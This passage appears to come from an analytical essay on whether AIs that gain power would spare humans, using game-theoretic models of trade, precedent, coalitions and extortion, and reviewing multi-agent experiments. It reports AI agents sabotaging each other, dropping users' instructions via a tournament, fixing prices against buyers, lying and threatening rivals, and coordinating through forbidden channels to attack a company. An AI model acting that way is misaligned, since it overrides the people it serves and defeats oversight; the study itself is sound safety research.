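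In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. The two sides can trade repeatedly, but a successful attack ends all trade between them. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. An agreement not to attack couldn't keep the peace, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, and the prospect of future contracts gives both sides a reason not to attack.

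Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights could also help here, by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

A more serious problem is that the gains from trade may never reach the 5,000 that an attacker gains in the model. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players valued later trades less, peace would generally just need more trades to become the better choice. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The effect is the same if, after each trade, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI will stop needing humans. These numbers are only illustrative, and with billions of small trades the risk per trade could be far lower. The model also assumes that an attacker will never gain more than the 5,000, although an AI could keep using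 the land and factories it had taken.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive disappears if AIs no longer gain from trading with humans. They think whether this happens depends on which resource the AIs are short of. An AI that lacks chips could pay humans to look after its servers, since humans don't need chips to live. An AI that lacks energy would prefer to use the energy that keeps humans alive. They also point to evidence that trade makes conflict less likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging about trade in general, but it concerns groups of people with similar abilities that could not easily do without each other.

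### What happens when two AIs can trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that a single AI player may be realistic, because the copies of the first AGI might act as one and because its arrival might discourage investment in others. They also warn that AIs able to coordinate easily with many copies of themselves could undo the result. If two separate AIs attack humans together, they have to share what they take, which makes an attack less attractive than it would be for a single AI. But they can still trade with each other afterwards, so they lose less by destroying their trade with humans.

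Suppose A and B each get half of the 5,000. At first, A gains 3 per round from trading with H. If B learns to supply nearly everything H sells, A might gain only 0.5 more per round by trading with H than by buying the same things from B. The table shows how many rounds it takes before peace has earned A more than an attack would.

| Situation | A's gain from an attack | A's loss per round after an attack | Rounds needed |
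|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 5,000 | 3 | 1,667 |
| Two AIs, and B can't replace H | 2,500 | 3 | 834 |
| Two AIs, and B can nearly replace H | 2,500 | 0.5 | 5,001 |
| The same, but A and B need human courts | 2,500 | 10.5 | 239 |

In the last row, A also gains 10 per round by trading with B, and the two AIs trust each other's contracts only because human courts enforce them. Attacking H would destroy the courts and end this trade too, so enforcing contracts would protect humans more than their labor would. The result can therefore still hold with a second AI, and may even become stronger, but it then depends on humans providing a service that isn't in the original model.

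This protection lasts only as long as A and B need human courts. No human court would enforce a contract to rob humans, so A and B would need another way to enforce one. If they found it, they could probably use it for their ordinary contracts too. Then they would no longer need the courts, and A would again lose only 0.5 per round.

### Hens, mice and property

On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that robbing humans would make AIs trust each other less. Their example is a man who collects eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees this would think he is a thief or refuse to do business with him. Similarly, AIs could respect each other's property but not human property without being inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AIs to prefer this to a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates control almost everything on Earth.

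Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the city that legally belongs to mice is about power more than reputation. The mice are ordinary animals that make the city's decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict the day of the revolution or the form of the next government, but they think anyone could see that the arrangement won't last. They expect the same of a world in which AIs do all the important work and humans hold the legal titles.

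Barnett responds to comparisons with animals by arguing that humans share no legal system with them, didn't inherit laws from them and can't make contracts with them. This difference is real, since humans, unlike mice, could hire a lawyer or tell B exactly what A had taken. But complaining helps only if someone has a reason to listen. People in conquered countries understood contracts, yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that until fairly recently, people often ignored the property rights of humans from other cultures.

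The mice example also combines the loss of power with the loss of property, which don't always go together. Some royal families lost everything, including their lives, but in several European monarchies the ruler lost the power to govern and kept palaces and a generous income. H might likewise lose control of the government and keep much of its property, which is all that Hanson's retirement requires.

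The hen's case is unusually easy because everyone agrees which animals are hens, and no farmer could become one. To rob humans without harming trust among themselves, AIs would need a line between protected and unprotected agents that is just as clear and that could never cause an AI to lose protection. The rule "humans have no rights" meets both conditions. A rule that denied rights to agents below a certain level of ability would be much more dangerous for AIs, because a newer model could make any of them comparatively stupid.

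### Protecting the weak as insurance

An AI that may be overtaken has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak. Barnett points out that AIs will "get old" as better ones replace them, so they may not want a custom of taking from those who can no longer compete. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as an advance commitment by most of the powerful to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over a majority without alerting people who would punish the plot. If the plot succeeded, everyone would expect the next one to find more support, and some members of the first majority would be in the next minority.

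A simple calculation shows how large this fear has to be. Let all property be worth *T*, of which humans own *h*. The AIs together own *T* − *h* now and would own *T* after robbing humans, and they divide the gains in proportion to what they already have. Let *p* be the added chance that an AI later loses everything because of the precedent. Robbing humans is then worth it to that AI only if

(1 − *p*) × *T* > *T* − *h*, which means *p* < *h*/*T*

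The precedent therefore protects humans if the added risk to an AI is greater than the human share of all property. When H owns 60 of the 100 units, an AI would have to expect an added risk of more than 60 percent. If the AIs' 40 units grow to 400, a risk just above 13 percent is enough, and if they grow to 4,000, about 1.5 percent is enough. The argument is weakest during the transition, when humans still own nearly everything, and stronger once they are Hanson's retirees with a small part of a huge economy. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that AIs won't let primates control almost everything applies much more to the transition than to the retirement.

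The added risk is substantial only if AIs are unsure of their future rank and can't permanently settle their relations. If A is confident of remaining the strongest, it has little to fear from a bad precedent. An AI that is stronger than all the others combined doesn't need the law. A and B could also rob H and then merge or make a binding agreement, so that no more robberies followed and *p* was zero. A might not mind being overtaken if its successor had the same goals, because the successor would use A's property for the same purposes.

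The number of AIs matters too. According to the same essay, three agents with as much power as everyone else put together could organize a takeover more easily than millions of people could. The law can protect powerless humans as long as enough powerful agents uphold it. But if A and B are the only powerful agents and both want to rob H, no majority is left to stop them. H then has to rely on B's fear that A will turn on B next, as in the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues.

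The closing of the English monasteries shows how a precedent for taking property can spread to some owners but not others. In 1536 Parliament gave Henry VIII the property of the smaller monasteries. In the same act it praised the great monasteries for their good religious life, and the heads of many large ones sat in the House of Lords. By 1540 those monasteries had been closed too. In 1547 Parliament took the endowments of the chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. But it didn't go on to take the property of ordinary landowners, many of whom bought monastic land. The great abbots would have been wise to defend the small houses, but the landowners were right to think their own property was safe. If AIs robbed humans, the AIs with the most to fear would probably be those most like humans in some relevant way, for example because they were old, weak or still owned by humans.

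*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a clear line between humans and AIs is dangerous for two reasons. It helps attackers coordinate, because each can guess which side the others will take. It also makes robbing humans look like a special case, so fewer of the attackers fear being robbed next. On this view, it would be better to have many different kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and trade and friendship between humans and AIs. The essay strongly opposes separate laws for the two groups.

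This conflicts with part of Salib and Goldstein's plan, which would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves without oversight, or to keep their affairs private, since an AI could use any of these to become too strong for humans. The plan would also impose harsh fines for small steps towards power. Such rules could keep AIs weak enough that they still gain from trading with humans. But the rules would also treat AIs as a separate class with worse terms, which would give A and B a shared grievance and a clear boundary between themselves and humans. Rules that depended on what an agent could do, and that also covered companies and augmented humans, would make that boundary less obvious, but they would be harder to write and enforce.

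### AIs that hold each other accountable

The science fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, wants AIs of many types to watch each other and prevent any one from becoming dominant, with humans taking part as far as they are able. He says people have used this method for 200 years to restrain kings, priests and demagogues. Markets, democracy, science, courts and sports all rely on rivals to find each other's mistakes, and he credits them with more wealth and progress than all hierarchies combined. He thinks intelligent AIs will notice this record.

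Brin also suggests that AIs may see no sign of other civilizations in space, conclude that most fell under rigid central control and stagnated, and so decide to try something else. This is very speculative, since the apparent absence could have many other explanations, including that life is rare. His historical argument is stronger, but it shows only that open competition benefits a society as a whole. An AI that already dominates might still prefer a large share of a stagnant world to a small share of a creative one. Brin admits that accountability is inconvenient for those at the top, that cheaters constantly threaten such systems, and that someone has to regulate them.

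Even if A and B hold each other accountable, they may do so only for what they do to each other. The American constitution of 1787 carefully divided power between branches of government and between states. These checks worked between the parties to the agreement, and those parties also promised to return people who had escaped from slavery to those who claimed to own them. A and B could similarly have honest courts, free competition and strict limits on each other's power, and use them to divide H's 60 units between themselves.

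Humans would benefit from such a system only if some AI gained by defending them. Brin's condition that humans take part as far as they are capable becomes less reassuring as AIs improve, because humans will be able to check less and less of what AIs do. The law could instead reward AIs for exposing plots against humans. American law already lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money they recover. If an AI that exposed a plot against H received a fifth of the threatened property, it would get 12 units. Like the earlier offers to informers, this would tempt an AI that was one of twenty plotters and would get 3 units from the robbery, but not A or B, which would each get 30. The AIs would still have to believe that H, or a court independent of the plotters, could pay the reward.

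## What changes if one of the AIs cares about humans

Humans could do well under an agreement they had no say in if one of the AIs that made it wanted them to. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AIs that coordinate will leave nothing for humans unless one of the AIs already cares about them. They mention this exception only briefly and don't expect it to apply, but it is worth examining because an AI that cared about humans might be able to protect them while giving up very little.

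### Paying for humans out of one AI's share

In the earlier merger example, A and B avoided a war by splitting 100 units 60–40. If A cares about H, it can propose 50 units for itself, 10 for H and 40 for B. B gets 40 either way, so it has no reason to object. If H's cities stand on land that B wants, A can offer B other land of the same value. H benefits from the arrangement but can't hold A to it.

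A single AI that cares about humans may be enough to get them included, whereas the coalition of partly aligned AIs discussed earlier had to be stronger than its opponents. If each AI has an independent 10 percent chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two AIs and 88 percent with twenty. As before, the second figure would be lower if the AIs were trained similarly. The other AIs must also need the caring AI's consent. If nineteen AIs can easily expel it, they may divide its resources along with H's.

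The price of sparing Earth looks tiny at first. In Yudkowsky's example of an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors, a gap for Earth costs only the light that would pass through it. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* on a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* between them, so it intercepts this fraction of the light:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Setting *R* to 6.4 million metres and *d* to 150 billion metres gives Yudkowsky's figure of about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI entitled to 10 percent of the Sun's output could supply Earth's sunlight from its share about 220 million times over. Even an AI with a millionth of the output could supply it about 2,200 times over.

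Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. He says that in "Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to", the outcome depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants and very little on his wealth. If Arnault spent his money on random $77 purchases, he would run out before he had made three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to buy. A reader replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But a particular stranger who expected $77 from him would still have been disappointed. The small share needed to spare humans matters only if some AI cares about the humans who actually exist.

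How much sunlight an AI would have to give up also depends on what it wants to preserve. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly 5 millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could move them into shelters and keep most of the sunlight it would otherwise have to let through to Earth.

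### What the sunlight figure leaves out

An AI might want Earth's mass as well as its sunlight. Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the Sun's planets, roughly five million times its share of the sunlight. An AI with a claim to 10 percent of that mass would be entitled to about 45 times the mass of Earth, so it could still save Earth by counting it as part of its share. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared Earth's share of the planets to the share of Earth's land that humans set aside as national parks, and another objected that the comparison should count economic value instead of size. The objection is a good one, because most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so if the AIs mainly wanted rock and metal from those planets, a 10 percent share wouldn't be enough to save it. Once the AIs could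 reach other stars, Earth would again be a small fraction of the material available.

The delay from sparing humans could be a bigger drawback for an AI. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that very fast industrial growth would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people. He finds this more plausible than humans dying because an AI built a shell around the Sun. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and thinks the delay would probably lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

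A month's delay is a small loss only for a patient AI. If A values everything 1 percent less for each month it has to wait, it loses 1 percent of the total value, which is ten million times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth. He adds that impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to accept deals from humans.

The month also becomes a large loss for A if it is racing B. Suppose each AI loses almost nothing if both slow down, but A loses 10 of its 60 units if it slows down alone. If A would give up at most 1 unit for H, it will protect H only if B is bound to slow down too. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because being a few days faster can win one AI a much larger share, even though it gains the AIs nothing as a group. So when A cares about H, A and B being able to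 make binding agreements can save H. In the earlier examples, where neither AI cared about H, the same ability removed B's reason to protect H.

Keeping humans alive would also require stopping them from building a rival superintelligence, which D'Angelo thought would be much easier than exterminating them. Soares thinks it would be harder, because humans would try to get around any monitoring. Another commenter answered that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. Even if the guards used ten times as much power as human bodies do, they would need only about 0.005 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This reply is convincing for AIs that already control everything, but less so for A and B during the transition, when humans can still hide a data centre or damage a power station and neither AI can spare much attention from the other.

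### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. If he is right, even a very weak preference for or against humans would matter more than that gain. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in, and helping strangers.

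Christiano also thinks a small amount of concern could easily arise by accident. Minds shaped by evolution or training have many messy preferences, so at least one of those preferences may favour weaker agents around them. Humans are the only example of minds this capable so far, and he thinks they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. AIs learn by imitating humans, and their developers reward them for treating people well. He accepts that this training may not produce real kindness, but sees no reason to be confident that it would leave AIs with a million times less kindness than humans have.

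One example is limited evidence, and humans evolved under conditions that AI training doesn't reproduce. Still, Christiano needs only a weak conclusion, since he is arguing against the claim that everyone would almost certainly die. He puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50 percent.

Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would fail to protect them. Together, these give about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motivation would exist and protect humans. He includes AIs that would spare humans in exchange for something from another party, such as an alien civilization. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.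 A reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 10 to 15 percent at most, mostly because of possible trades with aliens. These numbers are guesses, useful mainly for showing that the two disagree about how likely AIs are to care at all.

Soares's main objection is that an AI that cares slightly about humans may care about something other than what they want. People who want to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and so change nature beyond recognition. Similarly, an AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better. Even an AI that tried to give people what they wanted could ruin them by granting wishes they hadn't thought through, and it's unclear how it would handle a baby's wishes.

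Christiano replies that helping someone doesn't require a perfect theory of their wishes. If they plainly hate the proposed help, a helper who cares about them at all will try something else or leave them alone. This seems right for an AI that cares about people's own preferences, because humans can say they don't want to be replaced. The argument doesn't help against an AI that cares about human happiness or human faces, since it could produce more of either without consulting anyone. Soares conceded in the discussion that an AI might keep humans and distort them instead of killing them, which would make them beneficiaries only in a technical sense.

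A's other preferences could also outweigh its concern for humans. One of Yudkowsky's readers distinguishes caring a little from caring enough. If A would pay only a dollar for someone's survival, but the AIs are taking Earth apart and breathable air has become expensive, that person dies. Whether A cares enough depends on whether it would give humans a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of what it has.

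Suppose A could eventually reach a billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars. If A would give up at most one star for humans, it will leave a gap in its solar collectors for them, because it would lose less than a billionth of a star. But it will refuse a delay that loses it a billionth of everything, because that is a whole galaxy. If A would instead give up a millionth of whatever it has, it will accept both. Christiano and Greenblatt have this second kind of concern in mind. People often behave this way, giving more to charity as they get richer, but nobody knows which kind AI training would produce.

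### Threats against humans

Suppose A values H's survival as much as 20 units of its own. B doesn't care about H and can destroy it at a cost of 1 unit. The two AIs have agreed that A gets 60 units and B gets 40, but B now demands another 15 and threatens to destroy H if A refuses.

| What happens | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 45 + 20 = 65 | 55 |
| A refuses and B backs down | 60 + 20 = 80 | 40 |
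| A refuses and B destroys H | 60 | 39 |

If B threatens to harm H and A believes the threat, A does better to give in. If A didn't care about H, B would gain nothing by harming H and could leave it alone. A's concern can therefore give B a reason to threaten H. Greenblatt mentions such threats only as an unlikely possibility, but notes that they could lead to outcomes worse than death, because whoever makes a threat wants it to be as frightening as possible.

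B would lose a unit by following through on the threat, so A might reasonably ignore it. But if B can bind itself to keep a promise, it can also bind itself to carry out a threat. The methods that would let AIs trust each other's agreements, such as readable code, would also make their threats more believable.

A could protect H by adopting a policy of never paying. If *q* is the chance that A pays, B gains 15 units with probability *q* and loses 1 unit otherwise, so threatening is worthwhile when

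15*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* > 1/16

B must therefore be at least 94 percent sure that A will refuse. A would also have to adopt the policy of refusing before B makes any threat, because giving in looks better once B has committed itself. Readable code would help A, because B could see that it had nothing to gain from a threat. But if A commits to refusing and B commits to attacking, without either checking what the other has done, H is destroyed even though neither AI wanted that.

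Retaliation would make the policy of refusing easier to maintain. If it raised B's loss from carrying out the threat from 1 unit to 15, B would need at least an even chance of getting what it demands. Every AI that cares about humans also has to refuse. If a third AI, C, is known to give in, B can threaten H and send the demand to C. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms have a similar problem when families or companies pay anyway.

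A and B could also agree in advance that neither will harm anyone just to put pressure on the other. B would be more willing to sign if it had something of its own that A could threaten, such as machines that prove theorems. They would need to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining, and one test is to ask what B would do if A didn't care about H. If B would have used H's land for a factory anyway, asking A for compensation to leave it alone is a normal trade, but if B would have ignored H, the demand is extortion. B could disguise extortion as trade by pretending to want the land, so the agreement would work best between AIs that can inspect each other's goals.

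An AI that cares only slightly about humans is a poor target for extortion. If A would give up at most a billionth of its resources to save H, B couldn't even recover the resources it used in the attack. The slight concern Christiano has in mind would therefore rarely put humans at risk of being held hostage, but A would also have little reason to defend them when that took a lot of resources. An AI that cared deeply would give up a lot to defend them, and the others would have much more to gain by threatening them.

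### Caring about humans and respecting boundaries

An AI might also leave humans alone because it doesn't take what belongs to others, whoever they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this idea in *Being nicer than Clippy*, where Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He mainly discusses how humans should treat agents with different values, and he leaves open whether AIs would share this part of human ethics. His distinctions are still useful for asking what H should hope for in A.

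Carlsmith describes niceness as giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. A nice AI would count humans' wish to stay alive as a reason not to kill them. Niceness is different from wanting the world to contain more of something good. A utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible could in theory have the same reason as Clippy to take humans apart, since their atoms could produce more pleasure in some other form. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way would be dangerous to existing humans.

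Respect for boundaries is narrower. It means leaving others in control of their own bodies, homes and property, even when one could put these to better use. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who obey the law and are kind to their neighbours, but spend all their money on paperclips. Liberal societies tolerate odd hobbies, so the neighbours have no grounds to interfere. The group gradually becomes richer and more powerful than everyone else combined, by fair means. Most of the universe's resources end up as paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure place to live. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking what they own.

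If A cares about human survival, it might take all 60 of H's units and keep people alive on 1 unit. If A respects boundaries, it leaves the 60 alone. H is then a bystander, and A would need its consent for any trade. A also has no reason to replace humans with something it likes better. If B respects boundaries too, it won't threaten H to put pressure on A. Respect for boundaries protects weaker AIs as well as humans, so AIs that fear being overtaken have a selfish reason to support it, as in the earlier argument about precedents.

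Respecting boundaries would still leave gaps, however, because it's often unclear what belongs to whom, as Carlsmith acknowledges. For example, H owns land on Earth, but nobody owns the Sun. A and B could surround it with collectors, and Earth would freeze without their touching anything H legally owns. Respect for property also does nothing for people who have none. Carlsmith notes that a future in which everyone kept their property and obeyed the law could still lose love, joy and even consciousness if nobody with enough power wanted to preserve them.

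If all the powerful AIs respect boundaries, and the boundaries cover essentials such as sunlight, H is more secure than it would be if just one AI cared about it. H keeps what it owns, and its safety doesn't depend on how much any AI likes humans. But this requires nearly every powerful AI to respect boundaries, or enough of them to enforce boundaries on the rest. Carlsmith says that a boundary holds only because of ethics or hard power. If only A respects boundaries, it may leave H's 60 units alone but let B take them. H would then be better off if A cared about humans, because A would have a reason to spend part of its own share on stopping B.

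## How present AI agents treat rivals and humans

No AI has yet bargained with a rival over humanity's property, so no one has tested the three-party case directly. Researchers have instead given present AI agents conflicting instructions, set them up as competing sellers and let them choose between partners. Most of these agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agents already get into disputes and reach agreements, some of which leave out the people they work for.

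### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict over which programming language to use. The company's researchers ran three copies of one Claude model, each on its own computer, and told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. All three could change the program, which was on a fourth computer, so at most one could complete its task. The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model they tested. They had seen similar behaviour when people used Claude for real work.

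Copies of every model soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other. Each copy was only following its own instructions. The earlier example of two Claude threads told to book different flights left open whether they would fight over the destination, but these copies did fight.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one copy stopped the others from working by force, all but one copy gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or they never settled. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce (about 118 of the 120). Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

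These results fit Yudkowsky's claim that more capable agents will find ways to avoid wasteful fights. But the Mythos models often won by force first, then in some episodes undid their victory and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that being good at carrying out tasks doesn't make a model better at getting along with others, but does let it take forceful action sooner. These truces also depended on the goodwill of a copy that had already won. If A defeated H and then offered it generous terms, H would benefit from them but have no way to enforce them.

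The researchers assigned the goals in this experiment, and no copy had its own reason to prefer Rust to Go. Goals like these are probably easier to give up than goals an AI has acquired in training and pursues everywhere. That makes the truces less impressive but the fighting more worrying, because the copies sabotaged each other over something so minor.

### Where the truces left the users

Anthropic counts a truce when the agents agree to one, whether or not the people who instructed them also agree. The 98 percent figure therefore measures how often the copies reached a truce, not how often users kept control. The truces took at least two forms, which affected users very differently.

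In many episodes, the copies recognized that they had conflicting orders, apologized, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. The human became a party to the settlement because it depended on their decision. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the copies instead held a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the winning version. The copies working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust, and they abandoned both the program and their users' instructions.

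| How the conflict ended | Who chose the language | What happened to the users' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One copy won by force | The strongest copy | It followed one and blocked two |
| All but one copy gave up | The copy that carried on | One remained in force |
| Truce that called in a human | A human | The human could choose among them |
| Truce by tournament | The three copies, through a test | They followed one and dropped two |

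For the two users on the losing side, the tournament had much the same result as a defeat, but with less damage. They might have approved if asked. Three colleagues who wanted a faster program might accept whichever language won, but a user who needed TypeScript to work with other software would not. The users had lost their say in the agreement, but they could still inspect the result and order a different language, whereas H could not overrule a deal between AIs that it can no longer switch off.

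The copies also bargained over the rules. The Rust copy looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. To illustrate how far it could have gone, suppose the three copies are equally likely to win a fight, and fighting destroys half the value of the finished program. Each can then expect 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of that value from fighting. The other two would do better to accept any tournament that gave each of them more than a one-in-six chance of winning, so the Rust copy could choose tests that raised its own chance to almost two in three. The same reasoning applies to A and B if they settle a dispute by a contest over H's property.

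The losers kept their word without a court, a merger or a proof about each other's code. This is some evidence that AIs can keep agreements without these methods, but it is limited because the losers gave up nothing they would have used themselves.

### Sellers who agree on a price

In one market in the same study, the sellers reached an agreement at the buyers' expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximize its own profit. They all bought the same goods at the same wholesale price. In this type of game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller can win the market by charging slightly less than the rest. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls until almost no profit is left.

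The agents avoided a price war when they had a private channel. In the first round, one of them pointed out that they all paid a wholesale price of 10 and that undercutting each other would hurt everyone's margins, and it offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If the minimum had been 15, for example, a buyer would have paid about 5 more per item than under full competition. The buyers, who were the agreement's target in this report's terms, had no access to the channel and no say in the agreement.

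When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit minimum price, because sellers in a perfectly competitive market would also charge the same price. How far the shared price stayed above 10 matters more.

Up to eight sellers colluded, although Drexler expects larger numbers to make collusion harder. He also expects diversity to make it harder, but the study doesn't test this well because the agents had the same costs and orders. The agreement wasn't directed at humans in particular. The sellers would have had the same reason to overcharge an AI, and human sellers fix prices too. The study supports the general claim that rivals settle at the expense of those left out of the agreement, but it gives no reason to think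 that AIs would choose to leave out humans in particular.

Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. When the company left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Developers can therefore sometimes remove a tendency to collude, at least when they notice it and know its cause.

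### Copies of one model

The three programmers in Anthropic's experiment were copies of one model, so their truces might be weak evidence of how AIs from different companies would treat each other. Copies can more easily guess each other's thinking, and training may have taught them the same ideas about a fair way to end a conflict.

But being alike didn't always help them cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly hurt their scores. According to the argument about similar reasoning, copies should choose alike, and these agents did, but they made the choice that was worse for all of them. In a further experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded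 it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117.

Models from different companies vary widely in how they treat a partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares them in standard economic games. In purely competitive games, most played close to the strategy recommended in game theory. In trust games, scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in trust and cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. In a game where the partner could reject the split and leave both players with nothing, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

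So three Claude copies might make peace where a Claude model and a GPT model would not. Kokotajlo suggested that different companies' AIs might also form separate factions, though two AIs aren't enemies just because one is more generous than the other. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated through channels they weren't supposed to use and attacked the company Hugging Face. Anderson's account makes clear that the agents were pursuing the same task, so the incident is better evidence about coordination among like-minded agents than about deals between rivals.

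### Choosing a group

Earlier research on alliances used agents that learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, repeating whatever had earned them high scores. Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, found that simple agents of this kind failed to form useful alliances because each could gain by letting its ally down. The agents did form alliances once the researchers let them sign contracts that the game enforced. This is consistent with the three-party case, where binding agreements are also important.

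Language models don't have to learn from scratch how to discuss an alliance. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents form groups to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3, all models from 2024. A formula scored each group by its best member in mathematics, in factual knowledge and in logic, subtracted a penalty for coordination, and divided the rest equally among the members. Agents could stay in their group, join another or work alone. An episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds. The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of choosing a group.

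When the researchers just asked the agents what they preferred, 41.8 percent of episodes ended with stable groups, meaning that no agent wanted to move. The figure rose to 73.2 percent with a prompt that led the agents through each group's skills and costs. Random groups were stable 28.3 percent of the time. A major reason for instability was that agents changed their minds when they faced the same choice again. They repeated their answer 86 percent of the time with the longer prompt but only 64 percent with the simple question, which would make them unreliable allies in a plot against anyone.

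With the longer prompt, groups whose six agents all ran on Claude (81.2 percent) or GPT-4 (78.5 percent) were more stable than groups that mixed models, but all-Llama groups (62.3 percent) were less stable. The mixed groups answered more questions correctly than any single-model group. Agents can therefore have a reason to prefer partners unlike themselves, which would favour H as long as H could do things that A and B could not.

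"Stable" means only that the agents said they were content. Under the study's formula, every agent would have scored at least 0.51 working alone, but less than 0.20 in any pair and even less in a larger group, so the agents that stayed together were often making a mistake. None of the players were human, no member could expel another, and no group could take anything from outsiders. Guo and colleagues show how well older models settle on partners, but their experiment includes nothing like A and B throwing H out.

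### A shared taste for AI-written text

An AI might favour other AIs without any agreement, because it prefers the way they present themselves. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a human and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between two versions, as if recommending a purchase or a paper to read, and saw each pair in both orders. Human judges faced the same choices for descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

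| Description written by | Item | Humans who chose the AI version | Models that chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Product | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Paper | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Film | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Product | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Film | 57% | 56% |

The models favored AI-written text more than humans did in five of the six comparisons, and by a very wide margin for products. In the sixth, humans favored it slightly more. The human figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 judges, six for each type of item. The order of the options also strongly affected the models' choices. Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73 percent of the time.

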